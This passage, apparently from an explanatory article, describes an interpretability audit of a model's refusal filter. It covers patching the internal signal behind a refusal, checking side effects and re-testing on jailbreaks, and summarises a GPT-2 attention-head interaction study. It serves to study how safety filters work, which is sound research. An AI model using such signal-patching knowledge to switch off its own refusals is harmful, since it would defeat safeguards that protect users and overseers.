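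2. Copy the signal from the original request into the model while it processes "photograph the weeds". If the signal drives the refusal, the model should now refuse. Replacing the signal in the original request with its value from the edited one should make the model comply.
3. Check that these changes leave unrelated decisions alone. In the vision-language models described at the start, suppressing one highly ranked unit also ruined the readings on benign inputs.
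4. Repeat the tests on paraphrases and jailbreaks that played no part in finding the signal.

Interaction measures can help because components inside a model may also work together or substitute for one another. Aghilar and colleagues studied ten attention heads in GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The model had to complete a sentence that names two people and then repeats one of the names, so that the correct ending is the other name. They ran the model with all 1,024 combinations of the heads, replacing each missing head's output with its average, and measured how strongly the model's output favored the correct name.

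One head lowered that preference by 0.24 when it was the only one of the ten left active, but raised it by 0.78 in its most favorable combination. Testing heads one at a time would have missed its contribution. The strongest cooperation was between the one head that continues earlier patterns and the four heads that suppress the repeated name. The pattern-continuing head and a head that detects repeated words acted as substitutes. If the filter contains substitutes like these, removing one may change nothing even though the filter uses it.

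These results support claims about what would happen if heads were removed. The 0.78 figure is the best of 512 combinations, some of which leave the model with few working heads, so it may be weak evidence about the intact model. The interaction measures also did not show what each head does. Aghilar and colleagues took those roles from earlier research that had traced how information about the names moves through GPT-2. An auditor who wants to explain how a filter joins "strangle" to "a person" would likewise need to trace how information about those words moves through the filter.
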